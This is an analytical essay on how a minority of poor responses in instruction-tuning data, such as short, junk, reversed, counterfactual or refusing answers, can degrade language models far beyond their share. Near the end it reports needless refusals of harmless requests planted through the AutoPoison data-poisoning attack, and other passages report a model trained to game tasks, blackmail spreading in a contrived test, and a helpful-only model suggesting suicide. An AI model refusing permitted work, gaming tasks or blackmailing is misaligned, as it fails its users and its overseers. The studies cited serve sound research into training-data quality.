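On the other two benchmarks, the short responses did little or no harm to the listed-skills model. Its WildBench score barely changed, and its conversation score rose from 7.20 to 7.32. The four clean samples differed by more than that, so the rise is best read as no change. A developer who saw only these two scores would have had no reason to look for the 400 short responses.

The win rates in the table are all length-controlled. The researchers report raw win rates only for the models trained on clean data (37.1% and 40.8%). Since length control is designed to remove the penalty for brevity, training on short responses may have lowered the raw win rates more than the length-controlled ones.

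Sloppy responses did more damage than short ones on nearly every measure. A win rate of 0.77% is equivalent to about six wins in 805 comparisons, but the same model's MT-Bench score of 5.01 looks far less disastrous. LLaMA-2-7B, an older and weaker base model, scored lower on MT-Bench (4.44) after training on the 2,000 clean extracted-skills examples, yet its length-controlled win rate was 10.8%. The judge may well give a vague but relevant answer a middling score when grading it alone, but reject it when comparing it with a good answer.

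### Was the harm out of proportion?

Kaur and colleagues describe the harm as "super-proportionate". They propose calling this the "negative Pareto principle", after the rule of thumb that 80% of consequences come from 20% of causes. Checking the claim requires a definition of proportionate harm.

If the harm were proportional, a model trained on 20% bad responses would give bad answers to 20% of requests and answer the rest as well as a model trained on clean data. Even if the bad answers never won, its win rate would still be four-fifths of the clean model's, or 25.3% for the extracted-skills dataset and 28.9% for the listed-skills dataset.

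The junk model trained on extracted skills is 24.5 points below its floor, far more than noise in the test requests could plausibly explain. The junk model trained on listed skills is only 4.3 points below its floor, or roughly two standard errors. The short-response model is 1.3 points below its floor with extracted skills, which is within the noise, and 2.7 points above it with listed skills.

The floor is too low for short responses, however, because a competent paragraph sometimes wins. If short responses won half as often as full ones, proportional harm would leave win rates of 28.4% and 32.6%. The two short-response models scored 4.5 points and 1.0 point below those rates.

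Response length provides a second test that doesn't depend on a judge. Replacing 20% of the answers with bad ones could shorten the average answer by at most 20%, even if the bad ones were empty. With the extracted-skills dataset, the average fell by 38% for short responses and 61% for junk, so the effect was out of proportion to the share of bad responses, however short they were. With the listed-skills dataset, it fell by 20% and 17%, which is also more than proportional if the bad answers had any substantial length, but by a smaller margin.

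It is possible to go a step further and estimate what share of a model's answers were bad. If good answers average $\ell_g$ characters, bad ones average $\ell_b$, and the spoiled model's overall average is $\bar{\ell}$, the share of bad answers is

$$s = \frac{\ell_g - \bar{\ell}}{\ell_g - \ell_b}$$

One can use the clean model's average for $\ell_g$, but the value of $\ell_b$ is a guess. The simplest choice is the length of the printed example, 630 or 723 characters. For the extracted-skills model with short responses, a length of 630 gives (2,817 − 1,746) / (2,817 − 630), or 49%.

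That guess is probably too low. The clean models wrote answers 70% to 80% longer than the responses they had trained on, so the spoiled models' bad answers may also have been longer than the bad responses in their training data. The table below shows the estimate with and without an adjustment for this. The last column gives a separate estimate based on the win rate, assuming that bad answers never won.

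| Model | Bad share from length, printed examples | Bad share from length, stretched | Bad share from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted skills, short | 49% | 62% | 24% |
| Extracted skills, junk | 82% | 108% | 98% |
| Listed skills, short | 26% | 34% | 13% |
| Listed skills, junk | 23% | 31% | 32% |

This arithmetic is rough. It relies on one printed example of each kind, treats every answer as wholly good or wholly bad, and treats the length-controlled win rate as a simple average, which it isn't. The impossible share of 108% only means that the guessed length was a little too high.

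Still, the estimates of how often the models wrote junk agree quite well once the assumed lengths of the bad answers are increased. The extracted-skills model seems to have written junk almost every time, and the listed-skills model about a third of the time. For short responses, the win-rate column gives a much lower share than the length columns, as expected if short answers won some comparisons. To reconcile the two estimates using the increased lengths, short answers would have to win about 19% of the time in one dataset and 23% in the other, which is believable for competent but brief answers.

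On these figures, when 20% of the responses in the data were bad, more than 20% of the answers were bad in all four models. The share was moderately above 20% in three of them, and close to 100% in the other.

### Doubts about the collapse

The experiment covers one base model and one contamination rate, with a single reported run for each dataset. It therefore cannot show how much damage 5% junk would do, or how often the collapse would recur. If the extracted-skills model was close to a tipping point, another random seed might have produced a win rate of 20%.

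The training settings are a smaller worry. Kaur's team used a single learning rate and batch size for Mistral-7B throughout, so Moon and colleagues' warning about arbitrary settings applies. Different settings could easily change a gap of four or five points, but they seem less likely to explain a fall from 32% to under 1%, particularly as the researchers picked the best-looking of up to 15 checkpoints.

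The extracted-skills model's WildBench score of −47.50 is suspicious. It is identical to the listed-skills model's score, which is believable, and slightly better than the short-response model's. But the extracted-skills model lost nearly every comparison on AlpacaEval, while the short-response model won 24%. Other weak models in the study scored far lower on WildBench. Mistral-7B trained on all of Alpaca, for example, had a win rate of 8.6% and a WildBench score of −80.5. Most likely, someone copied the listed-skills score into the wrong row.

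The study's full results may contain another error of this kind. They give the same length-controlled win rate, 36.18%, for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B after training on the clean listed-skills data. The figure fits Mistral's other scores better than Gemma's, so the baseline for the contamination experiment is probably sound.

The copying errors in the table do not disprove the collapse. The win rate, average length and conversation score all point to a model that had switched almost entirely to junk. But accidentally training on a file with far too many junk responses would have produced the same pattern, and a single run cannot rule that out. Until someone repeats the experiment, I would treat the 0.77% as evidence that a collapse can happen when 20% of the responses are poor, not as the expected result.

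The junk responses may not represent the work of careless people well. GPT-4-Turbo wrote all 400 to one specification, so they probably share a voice, like the breezy, noncommittal one in the printed example, whereas real contributors cut corners in many different ways. A model may learn one repeated fault more easily than a mixture of faults, in which case the experiment overstates the danger from careless contributors. The experiment would more closely match training on responses from a teacher model with a consistent flaw.

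### Does better data protect a model?

The poor responses lowered the win rate by 31 points in the dataset with extracted skills and by 12 points in the dataset with listed skills. This may be because better data partly protects a model from the bad responses mixed into it.

The listed-skills dataset seems to be better. The researchers trained five base models on clean samples of three sizes from both datasets, and the listed-skills version had the higher length-controlled win rate in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception is the Gemma result that may be a copying error. The listed-skills model also lost less of its response length and win rate when the training data included short responses.

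But the two datasets differ in more than quality. They contain different requests, and the teacher model wrote a new set of bad responses for each, so one set may have been worse, or more uniform, than the other. Chance in training could also have contributed. Before the spoiling, the datasets were only 4.6 points apart, a small difference to explain the 24-point gap afterwards.

A fair test would keep the requests and the 400 bad responses fixed and vary only the quality of the other 1,600 responses. For example, an older teacher model could write the 1,600 for one version and a newer model could write them for another. If the model trained on the better 1,600 lost less, that would show that good responses protect against the effects of bad ones. The idea is plausible but weakly supported, so a developer with an excellent dataset should still check for bad responses.

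The description of the main finding also varies in strength. The discussion of the results calls the harm super-proportionate, whereas the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 mentions only "a noticeable degradation in performance". The milder wording fits three of the four spoiled models better. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary and ask for a more rigorous investigation.

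### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment, either with the same models or with newer ones. Several later studies are similar but test something different.

*Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) is the closest in design to the 2024 experiment. It also starts from a clean dataset, which combines 9,000 filtered Alpaca examples with 3,000 from Dolly, and spoils a set share of the responses. It tests four kinds of fault at four contamination rates, a range the 2024 experiment lacked. In one kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote responses that keep to the format of the request but contradict its details. None of the four is a lazy answer or a competent short one, so the study cannot confirm or refute the 2024 figures.

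*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports on training GPT-4o, a finished chat model, with data that included incorrect responses. Accuracy and safety both fell sharply when only 10% of the data was wrong. This supports the general idea that a small share of bad data can do disproportionate harm. But GPT-4o answered almost perfectly before this extra training, so the bad data was damaging behavior the model had already learned, whereas the base model in the 2024 experiment was still learning it.

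*ReSURE* (2025) used more ordinary low-quality data to study training on conversations with several turns. It combined 20,000 samples each from ChatAlpaca, ShareGPT and OpenAssistant, representing high, normal and low quality respectively, in different mixtures. The requests changed along with the responses, so the effect of bad answers cannot be isolated. The weaker sources also made up at least half of each mixture, compared with 20% in the 2024 experiment.

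There is some evidence that short examples also shorten the responses of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning Eliciting Efficient Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) mixed short chains of reasoning with long ones, using the same questions and an equivalent number of examples. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture wrote responses 47.6% shorter on average than a model trained on long chains alone. Its accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.6% on the maths test MATH500, and from 53.3% to 60% on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students.

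Those short chains were carefully made, and the tests have definite right answers, so brevity did not lower scores. This result suggests caution in interpreting the short-response condition in the 2024 experiment, because a model that copies the brevity of some of its examples has not necessarily become less capable.

The most recent related study, *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026), uses newer base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. It ranks the examples in existing collections by various measures of quality and compares models trained on different selections. The study adds no bad responses, so it cannot show how much harm a known number of them would do.

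The lack of a replication is surprising, because one would take little computing. Kaur and colleagues report that training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples for 15 epochs took about 15 minutes on four H100 graphics processors, so a run with 2,000 examples should need about two processor-hours. Testing junk and short responses at five contamination rates, on both datasets and with three random seeds, would take 60 runs and about 120 processor-hours, not counting the clean baselines or the judge model's fees. Kaur and colleagues used the same amount of computing in total for the models they reported in 2024.

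## Why a minority of bad responses can change most outputs

A model that imitated its training data perfectly would not amplify bad responses, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a fifth of the responses are junk and nothing in the requests distinguishes them, such a model would write junk a fifth of the time. The models in the 2024 experiment gave bad responses more often than their training data did, three of them moderately more often and one almost always. There are at least five plausible reasons, and several could apply at once.

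### A habit of stopping

In a short response, the end marker comes after the first paragraph. A model that imitated the training data exactly would end 20% of its answers there and write the rest to full length. If a full answer has six paragraphs, the average answer would have five, or 83% of full length.

A cruder lesson is that any paragraph break may be the end. Suppose a full answer has $n$ paragraphs and the model stops at each break with probability $h$. It always writes the first paragraph, writes the second with probability $1-h$, the third with probability $(1-h)^2$, and so on. The expected number of paragraphs is

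$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(1-h)^k = \frac{1-(1-h)^n}{h}$$

With $h = 0.2$ and $n = 6$, this comes to 3.7 paragraphs, or 61% of full length. The extracted-skills model trained with short responses wrote answers 62% as long as its clean counterpart's. This match illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, because six paragraphs is a guess. Four would give 74% and eight would give 52%. The listed-skills model kept 80% of its length, close to the exact imitator's 83%, so the habit may hardly have spread in that model.

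The average length also doesn't show how answers became shorter. If the model settles on either one paragraph or all six at the outset, it would average 3.7 paragraphs by writing the short answer 46% of the time. If it instead has a 20% chance of stopping after each paragraph, the average would be the same, but 20% of answers would have one paragraph, 33% would have six and 47% would fall in between. A histogram of answer lengths would distinguish the two.

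Some evidence suggests that a simple, general change can control when a model stops writing. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) adjusted the token probabilities of the base model Llama-2-7B with three handwritten rules and no training. One rule steadily raised the end marker's score as the answer grew, another penalised repetition, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 words. The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons with an instruction-tuned version of the same model, against 2.4% for the unadjusted base model. Without the end-marker rule, it won 10.4%. A general push towards stopping can therefore improve responses considerably, but the experiment doesn't show that training on short responses creates one. Ordinary training rewards the end marker only where a response ends. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026),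 which aims for concise clinical answers, deliberately adds a term to the loss that raises the end marker's probability at every position past a set budget.

Other work suggests that models settle the length of an answer early. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small networks to predict an answer's length from a model's internal state before the model had written any of the answer. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths in instruction-tuned models, including a version of Mistral-7B, and more weakly in base models. But much of this correlation may reflect the request rather than a plan, since a recipe needs a longer answer than the name of a capital city. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) identifies the same problem in reasoning tasks, including one where the length of the reasoning follows the length of the input.

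An experimenter can test for this directly, without retraining, by giving the model trained on bad responses the first two or three paragraphs of a full answer and measuring the probability of the end marker at the next paragraph break. If that probability is high compared with that of a model trained without the bad responses, the tendency to stop early has spread.

### The ceiling set by the longest examples

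Models clearly learn how long their responses should be from instruction tuning. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made three versions of a dataset of 180,000 chat examples by removing responses longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. GLM-4-9B was trained on each version and asked for articles of up to 4,000 words. The three resulting models reached about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, although the base model had seen far longer documents. Raising the cutoff from 1,000 to 2,000 words restored only about 2% of the original examples but doubled the maximum output length.

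Models have been slow to exceed the limit because responses of that length are rare. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs* (2024), which builds on LongWriter's data, repeats the estimate that only 0.1% of chat examples exceed 2,000 words. On *WritingBench* (2025), a test of writing ability, most models still stopped at around 3,000 tokens, and LongWriter was one of two exceptions.

A length ceiling cannot explain the 2024 result, because the spoiled datasets still contained 1,600 full-length responses, so their longest examples were about as long as before. Adding long examples also doesn't always raise the ceiling. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 long web texts paired with machine-written requests, the model did no better at reaching the requested lengths than without them. Bai and colleagues blamed messy texts and unrealistic requests.

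### Weight in the loss

Short responses were a fifth of the examples but a much smaller part of the text. Full responses in the extracted-skills dataset averaged 1,645 characters, according to Kaur and colleagues. If their printed short example, at 630 characters, is typical, short responses supplied only about 9% of the response tokens. The effect of this depends on how the software averages the loss. Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss on token $t$ of response $i$, which has $T_i$ tokens. The two common choices are

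$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i T_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

With per-token averaging, the best fit is still a model that gives short responses 20% of the time, even though they make up only 9% of the tokens. Which kind of answer the model gives depends on its predictions at particular points, such as the first word and the first paragraph break, and each response counts once at each of these points. The small token share means only that short responses contribute less to the total training updates while training is unfinished.

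Per-example averaging changes the target itself. Each token in a short response now counts 2.6 times as much as one in a full response (1,645 divided by 630), so the best-fitting share of short answers becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 2.6}{0.2 \times 2.6 + 0.8} \approx 39\%$$

An exact imitator would therefore write almost twice as many short answers as the dataset contains. For junk responses as long as the printed one, the figure is 36%. That could explain the moderate excesses in the 2024 experiment but not the near-total collapse.

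Kaur's team lists its learning rates and batch sizes but not its averaging rule, and mentions that unlisted defaults may differ between the two training packages it used. Bai and colleagues switched from per-example to per-token averaging after finding that per-example averaging hurt long outputs. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on an Nvidia model, describes the opposite switch, from per-token to per-example averaging, to stop long outputs from dominating. The rule can also change by accident, because software that processes a batch one response at a time and averages within each piece is using per-example averaging, regardless of how the setting is labeled.

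The end marker's weight also matters. Stergiadis, Belligoli and colleagues point out in *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) that the marker is one token among several hundred, so averaging dilutes the only part of the loss that directly teaches a model when to stop. When they trained Llama-2-7B to write news summaries of up to 250 characters, counting the end marker ten times cut the share of overlong summaries from 7.6% to 1.8%. The extra weight didn't help on another dataset, where summaries had to respect varying limits. They suspect that a cluster of very short summaries in that dataset was already pulling the model towards short text, which would be a small natural example of a minority of short responses affecting the other outputs.

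### Sloppy openings and careless assistants

A language model tends to continue a text in the manner in which it began. The printed junk response opens with "Oh, for your presentation, just start by", and a careful answer is unlikely to follow that opening. This tendency keeps sloppy answers sloppy to the end, but the number of sloppy answers depends on how often the model opens that way.

The method of choosing tokens could make such openings far more common. Suppose 20% of responses are junk and half of those start with "Oh", while the careful responses vary so much that no other first word starts more than 8% of all responses. A model that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities opens with "Oh" 10% of the time. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, it opens with "Oh" every time, even though most of the training responses are careful. Hewitt and colleagues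 reported a result consistent with this. They trained models on single narrow tasks and used greedy decoding. Models trained on poems or maths problems still gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions, but the one trained on chess games answered nearly everything with chess moves. They suspected this was partly because nearly all chess games start with one of a few moves. Regenerating the collapsed model's answers at several levels of randomness would show whether the decoding method had this effect in 2024.

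Another possibility is that the model infers what kind of assistant would have written the responses. On this view, often called the persona selection model, a base model can imitate many characters, and instruction tuning selects one that fits the examples. Selection alone does not explain why a minority of bad responses would change most outputs. If a fifth of the examples are careless, the character that fits them best is careless a fifth of the time. Careless outputs would become more common than that only if the base model cannot readily imitate such a character.

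A rough calculation shows how a minority of bad responses could have this effect. Suppose a base model can play two characters, one who writes junk once in a thousand answers and another who writes it half the time. For a dataset of 1,600 good answers and 400 junk ones, the log-probability is about −2,765 under the first character and −1,386 under the second. The second fits far better, even though its junk rate is two and a half times that of the data, because 400 junk answers are nearly impossible under the first. A third character with a junk rate of 20% would fit better than both, at −1,001, but it is unknown whether base models lack such intermediate characters.

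The closest experimental evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026). The researchers trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 fixed requests, varied the share of responses that came from Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than other models, and checked whether traits increased in a straight line with that share. One trait, doubting that the year was really 2026, rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. Another, resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, appeared with fewer Gemini responses than a straight line predicted, although the results were noisy. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 requests, most with no obvious connection to blackmail, was enough to increase it. The researchers call the mixing results mild evidence for explanations based on persona. Because the disproportionate effect depended on the trait, findings about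 blackmail or emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) may not carry over to sloppiness.

### Fifteen passes over the same examples

Making up to 15 passes over the training data repeats good and bad responses equally, so the target stays at 20%, but the repetition does make a model overconfident. When Kaur's team trained a model for 15 passes on clean data, its validation loss rose, which means that the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell from about 31% after the second pass to 11% after the last.

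If a fifth of the training responses are bad, an overconfident model may assign nearly all the probability on each request to either good or bad answers, instead of splitting it 80:20. If its errors are evenly balanced, a fifth of its answers will still be bad. For that share to rise, there must be a further bias, such as bad responses being easier to memorise because they are repetitive.

This explanation predicts that the share of bad answers grows with each training pass. The team saved a checkpoint after every pass, so the prediction could be tested by generating and grading new answers from each checkpoint. The test would also need a clean model at the same stage for comparison, because answers can get shorter for harmless reasons. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), a Llama-2-7B model trained on refined versions of the thousand longest Alpaca responses wrote progressively shorter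 answers over most of its training while its win rate rose.

### Cues in the request

This assumes that the request doesn't indicate which kind of answer to give. If every short response followed a request for brevity, a model could learn to be brief when asked. Kaur's team told the teacher model to answer in one paragraph, but the printed training request doesn't include that instruction. The trained model therefore had to assign some probability to both kinds of answer for every request.

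LongWriter shows how much a cue in the request can limit the effect of an unusual minority of responses. Bai and colleagues added 6,000 very long responses, about 3% of the total, to 180,000 chat examples and raised the model's maximum output to between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Answers to requests for shorter pieces did not generally become longer. The added requests called for long answers, and the test requests stated a word count. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar limit without an explicit instruction. Their maths-trained model closely followed the format of its training data on maths-like requests, but its other responses usually showed only traces of that format, such as a stray number at the end.

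A trait spreads more when the context it was trained in resembles the model's normal one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training models to game their tasks while playing a role such as "Competitor". When the researchers first made the role's responses resemble the model's default ones, a measure of how far the gaming stayed confined to the role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. Bad responses to ordinary requests, in the same format as the good ones, have no separate context to confine them. An accidental cue can also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean examples without the cue can strengthen a model's association between the cue and the trait.

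### An ablation to separate the explanations

An ablation changes one ingredient of an experiment at a time. The most useful one here would keep the 2,000 requests and the 400 short responses but leave the short responses' end markers out of the loss, so the model would train on their wording without the signal to stop. If its answers returned to full length, the end markers caused the shortening. If they stayed short, the more likely cause would be the terse wording or the character it implied. A few more ablations would test the other explanations.

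| Change to the spoiled run | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Leave out the short responses' end markers | Stopping habit: answers regain their length, and the original model shows a raised chance of stopping at later breaks |
| Switch from per-example to per-token averaging | Weight in the loss: the share of short answers falls from about 39% towards 20% |
| Rewrite the junk in many voices, equally careless | Shared openings: junk becomes much rarer. Careless assistant: it stays common |
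| Test the model after every pass | Repetition: the bad share keeps growing, with no similar trend in the clean model |
| Add "answer in one paragraph" to the 400 requests | Missing cue: ordinary requests get full answers again |

The junk versions should also be as long as the clean responses, so that the tests don't mix brevity with sloppiness.

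## Irrelevant, false, garbled and refusing responses

The 2024 experiment tested only short and junk responses, at a single contamination rate. Later studies cover other faults and a range of rates, and the harm varies greatly by fault. A model trained on data in which a quarter of the responses answer the wrong request still mostly answers the request it is given, but if that quarter is instead text written backwards, nearly everything the model writes comes out backwards. The harm seems to depend largely on whether the bad responses share a pattern that the model can learn.

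### Four faults at four rates

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani published the widest comparison, *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, in November 2025. They trained 23 small models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters, 11 of them base models and 12 already instruction-tuned. They corrupted the responses in a clean dataset of 11,265 examples in four ways. They reversed the letters ("latipac ehT"), reversed the word order, swapped each answer for the answer to another request, or replaced it with a counterfactual one, in the right format but with contradictory content. For example, the counterfactual response to a request for the three largest countries lists Vatican City, Monaco and San Marino.

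Each fault affected 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the responses. Only the 12 tuned models received the swapped and counterfactual data, so there were 280 trained models in all. The models answered 2,018 questions, many on science, history and geography. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer showed the fault and, separately, whether it was correct. Software put reversed letters or words back in order before the check for correctness.

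| Fault | Answers that show the fault | Accuracy | Grammatical answers at the 25% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters reversed | Nearly all, from the 25% rate upwards | Near 0% from the 25% rate upwards | Under 20% |
| Words reversed | Nearly all, from the 25% rate upwards | About 45% at the 25% rate, then lower | Under 20% |
| Swapped | Rise gradually, nearly all only at 100% | Falls gradually from about 80% to 0% | Nearly all |
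| Counterfactual | Level off at about 70% | About 25%, even at high rates | Nearly all |

At the 25% rate, an exact imitator would write backwards a quarter of the time, but models trained on either of the two reversals did so almost every time. Shared openings may again be the reason. Most reversed responses start with a full stop, whereas normal ones start with many different words, so greedy decoding could pick the full stop every time.

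Swapped responses contain no such pattern for the model to learn. They are the clean responses in a different order, so they open like clean ones, but they are wrong in thousands of different ways. When 75% of the responses are swapped, the right subject still has a quarter of the probability, far more than any wrong subject. A model that favours the most likely answer will therefore stay on topic until almost no correct examples remain. Consistent with this, the similarity between the models' answers and the reference answers stayed between 75% and 85% at swap rates up to 75%, then fell to 15% or less when every response was wrong. Counterfactual responses, by contrast, are wrong in a predictable way, so the model can learn a rule (do what the request says, with the opposite content) and apply it to new questions.

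*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) also reports performance that falls slowly at first and then steeply as the share of poor data rises. The study continued a chat model's general text training on tweets, so it is a parallel to instruction tuning, not an example of it. The model scored 72.1 on a science reasoning test when the text contained no "junk" tweets (short, popular ones), 71.2 when they made up 20% of it, 69.3 at 50% and 57.2 at 100%.

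The near-zero accuracy for reversed letters reflects poor backwards spelling as well as any loss of knowledge. A token often covers several letters, so spelling backwards is hard for models, and most scored below 5% at every rate. The software also reverses every answer, which garbles any that a model wrote forwards. This probably explains why the base version of Llama-3.2-3B had 47% accuracy at the 25% rate, far above almost every other model, even though its answers, once the software had reversed them, had a word overlap with the reference answers of only 2.8 out of 100. At the 50% rate, where its accuracy had collapsed, the overlap was 8.9. Most likely the model was still writing many answers forwards at the lower rate, and the judge credited them anyway. Overlap rose between those two rates in 21 of the 23 models, so others may have written some forward answers too. The collapse at 25%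 may be slightly less complete than it looks, but it is hard to dismiss, because the judge found the reversed pattern in nearly all the answers.

A bigger weakness is that Scaria and colleagues never trained a model on the clean dataset alone. They compared the models trained on faulty data with tuned models that had received no further training, so the study can't separate the effect of the faults from the effect of more training. The untouched models' answers averaged 76% similarity to the references, while models trained with 25% swapped responses reached 78–79%. The swapped answers are unlikely to have helped, and the dataset's style was probably just closer to that of the references. The lowest fault rate the study tested is also well above what most developers would expect to find in their data.

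### Do more capable models copy falsehoods more readily?

Scaria and colleagues describe a "capability curse" in which larger and better models were more likely to adopt the counterfactual pattern. Within the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, larger models followed the pattern in more of their answers. Phi-4-mini, the most accurate model at the start, lost the most accuracy.

That second observation is weak evidence. Phi-4-mini began at 97% and the smallest Gemma model at 42%. If false training data had pushed both down to 25%, the first would have lost 72 points and the second 17, even if both copied falsehoods equally readily. The trend within families is more persuasive. However, keeping a poem's form while contradicting its brief takes some skill, so a weak model may try, fail and not be counted as a copier. Every model was also trained with the same learning rate and number of passes, which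 may have suited some sizes better than others.

Evidence from other tasks doesn't show a simple trend with model size. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, GPT-2 lost 16 points of accuracy, Qwen2 lost 37 and Llama lost 9. In a task that required finding answers in a passage, their scores fell by 4, 18 and 12 points respectively when 40% of the training answers were wrong. These figures are noisy. Llama scored higher with 30% wrong labels than with none, and its question-answering score was 52 with 30% wrong answers but 74 with 40%.

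A model that learns well will probably learn any regularity in the data, including a false one. A developer therefore can't count on a strong base model to ignore consistent errors, though this is no reason to choose a weaker model.

### Errors in the request and errors in the response

Li and Sen also put errors into the inputs while leaving the responses alone. In 20% to 40% of the examples, they misspelled about a tenth of the words or broke the grammar in about 15% of them. All but one of the 54 resulting scores were within three points of the score for clean data. The exception was an eight-point gain for GPT-2, which looks like an accident because less misspelling had made no difference. Li and Sen say in the preprint that wrong labels "consistently" did the most damage, but say "generally" in the published version, which covers five models and four tasks.

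The corruption in their translation task resembles the answer swapping in the study of small models. Replacing 40% of the French translations with unrelated sentences lowered Llama's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 52.0 to 50.4, and Qwen2's from 44.8 to 42.7. GPT-2, which could hardly translate at all, lost nearly two-thirds of its already low score.

Training on damaged instructions sometimes even improves a model's test scores. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, trained four base models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 122,806 examples, after deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words in some or all of the instructions. Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.6% on the knowledge test MMLU when every instruction was damaged and 78.1% when all were clean. Most gains on ordinary test questions were this small,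 and some scores fell.

The benefit was larger when the test instructions also contained errors. On hard reasoning tasks with every instruction damaged, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 50.6% after training on clean instructions and 54.8% after training with half the instructions damaged. But the untuned model had scored 54.9%, so the damaged training instructions may only have kept tuning from making the model more fragile.

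Because the loss usually leaves out the request, a misspelled request makes the response a little harder to predict but does not reward the model for misspelling. The model can also often infer a garbled task from the rest of the prompt. Alajrami and colleagues damaged only the instruction and not the accompanying text, so a model could tell from a list of answer options what the question was probably about. This kind of inference fails when the damage changes the task itself. For example, Llama-70B gave the wrong answer when "correct adjective order" became "following adjective order". Anyone who can check only some of the data should mainly check responses, and should look in requests for missing or misleading content more than for typing errors.

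### When wrong answers still teach

Wrong responses are not always harmful. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions to maths problems. A teacher model had written the solutions, which included expressions of doubt, checks and changes of approach. One version of the dataset contained only solutions with correct final answers, and another only solutions with incorrect ones.

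| Training data | Average score on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| None (the model as it was) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct solutions, 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct solutions, all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Correct solutions, all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct solutions, all reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% |
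| Correct solutions, unrelated steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

Solutions that were all wrong gave the model about two-thirds of the benefit of correct ones. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because 2.5 of the 3.2 points between the two models' average scores come from one of the four tests, the 2024 AIME. It has only 30 problems, and the models differed by three of them. Disrupting the order of the reasoning did much more damage when it affected every step. With a third of the steps shuffled, deleted or inserted, the scores were 62% to 64%, about the same as with wrong answers.

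Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, reached a similar conclusion while building a large reasoning dataset. They generated 63,200 answers to maths questions and tried different ways of choosing half of them. A model trained on a random half scored 64.8% on maths tests, compared with 61.4% for one trained on a half verified by a GPT model and 65.6% for one trained on all the answers. For code and science, too, the best filters did no better than using everything. Filtering for correctness probably also removes hard questions, because those are the ones a teacher model gets wrong, and training on hard questions may help a model more than the wrong answers harm it.

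These results come from a favourable setting. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve 85% of the problems in one of the tests, so the training mainly taught it to try something, check it and go back. A long solution with a wrong result can demonstrate this well, since it may contain dozens of sound steps and one slip. The errors also came from genuine attempts and presumably varied from problem to problem, so there was no false rule to learn. Under these conditions, the form of a response matters more than its correctness.

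The opposite holds when a response contains little besides the fact itself. If a short answer gives the wrong dose of a drug, the rest of the response contains no sound method for the model to copy. The opposite also holds when the errors follow a rule, as in the counterfactual data. Both reasoning studies measured success at solving problems, so they wouldn't have detected a model that had become less honest or less careful elsewhere.

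### Needless refusals

Refusals tend to open in the same few ways, such as "I'm sorry, but", so one would expect them to spread easily. Two papers from 2023 support this. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues found that models tuned with the refusals and other safety-minded answers common in open datasets did 4% to 33% worse on tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and coding than models tuned without them. Shu, Wang and colleagues tested refusals more directly in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, which introduced the AutoPoison attack. They had a chatbot write polite refusals, with plausible excuses, to harmless requests. Putting these into at most a tenth of a 52,000-example dataset made the trained models refuse other harmless requests, again with excuses.

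Later work suggests that refusals are not always contamination. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2024) that a few hundred examples of safe answers to dangerous requests, about 3% of the training data, made a model much safer with little loss of ability. Adding too many made it refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

Removing all refusals also has a drawback. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI made for internal use. OpenAI left refusals and safety-related requests out of the model's later training and rewarded it for answering everything. In tests, 7% of its answers were malicious or encouraged something illegal or unethical. These included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

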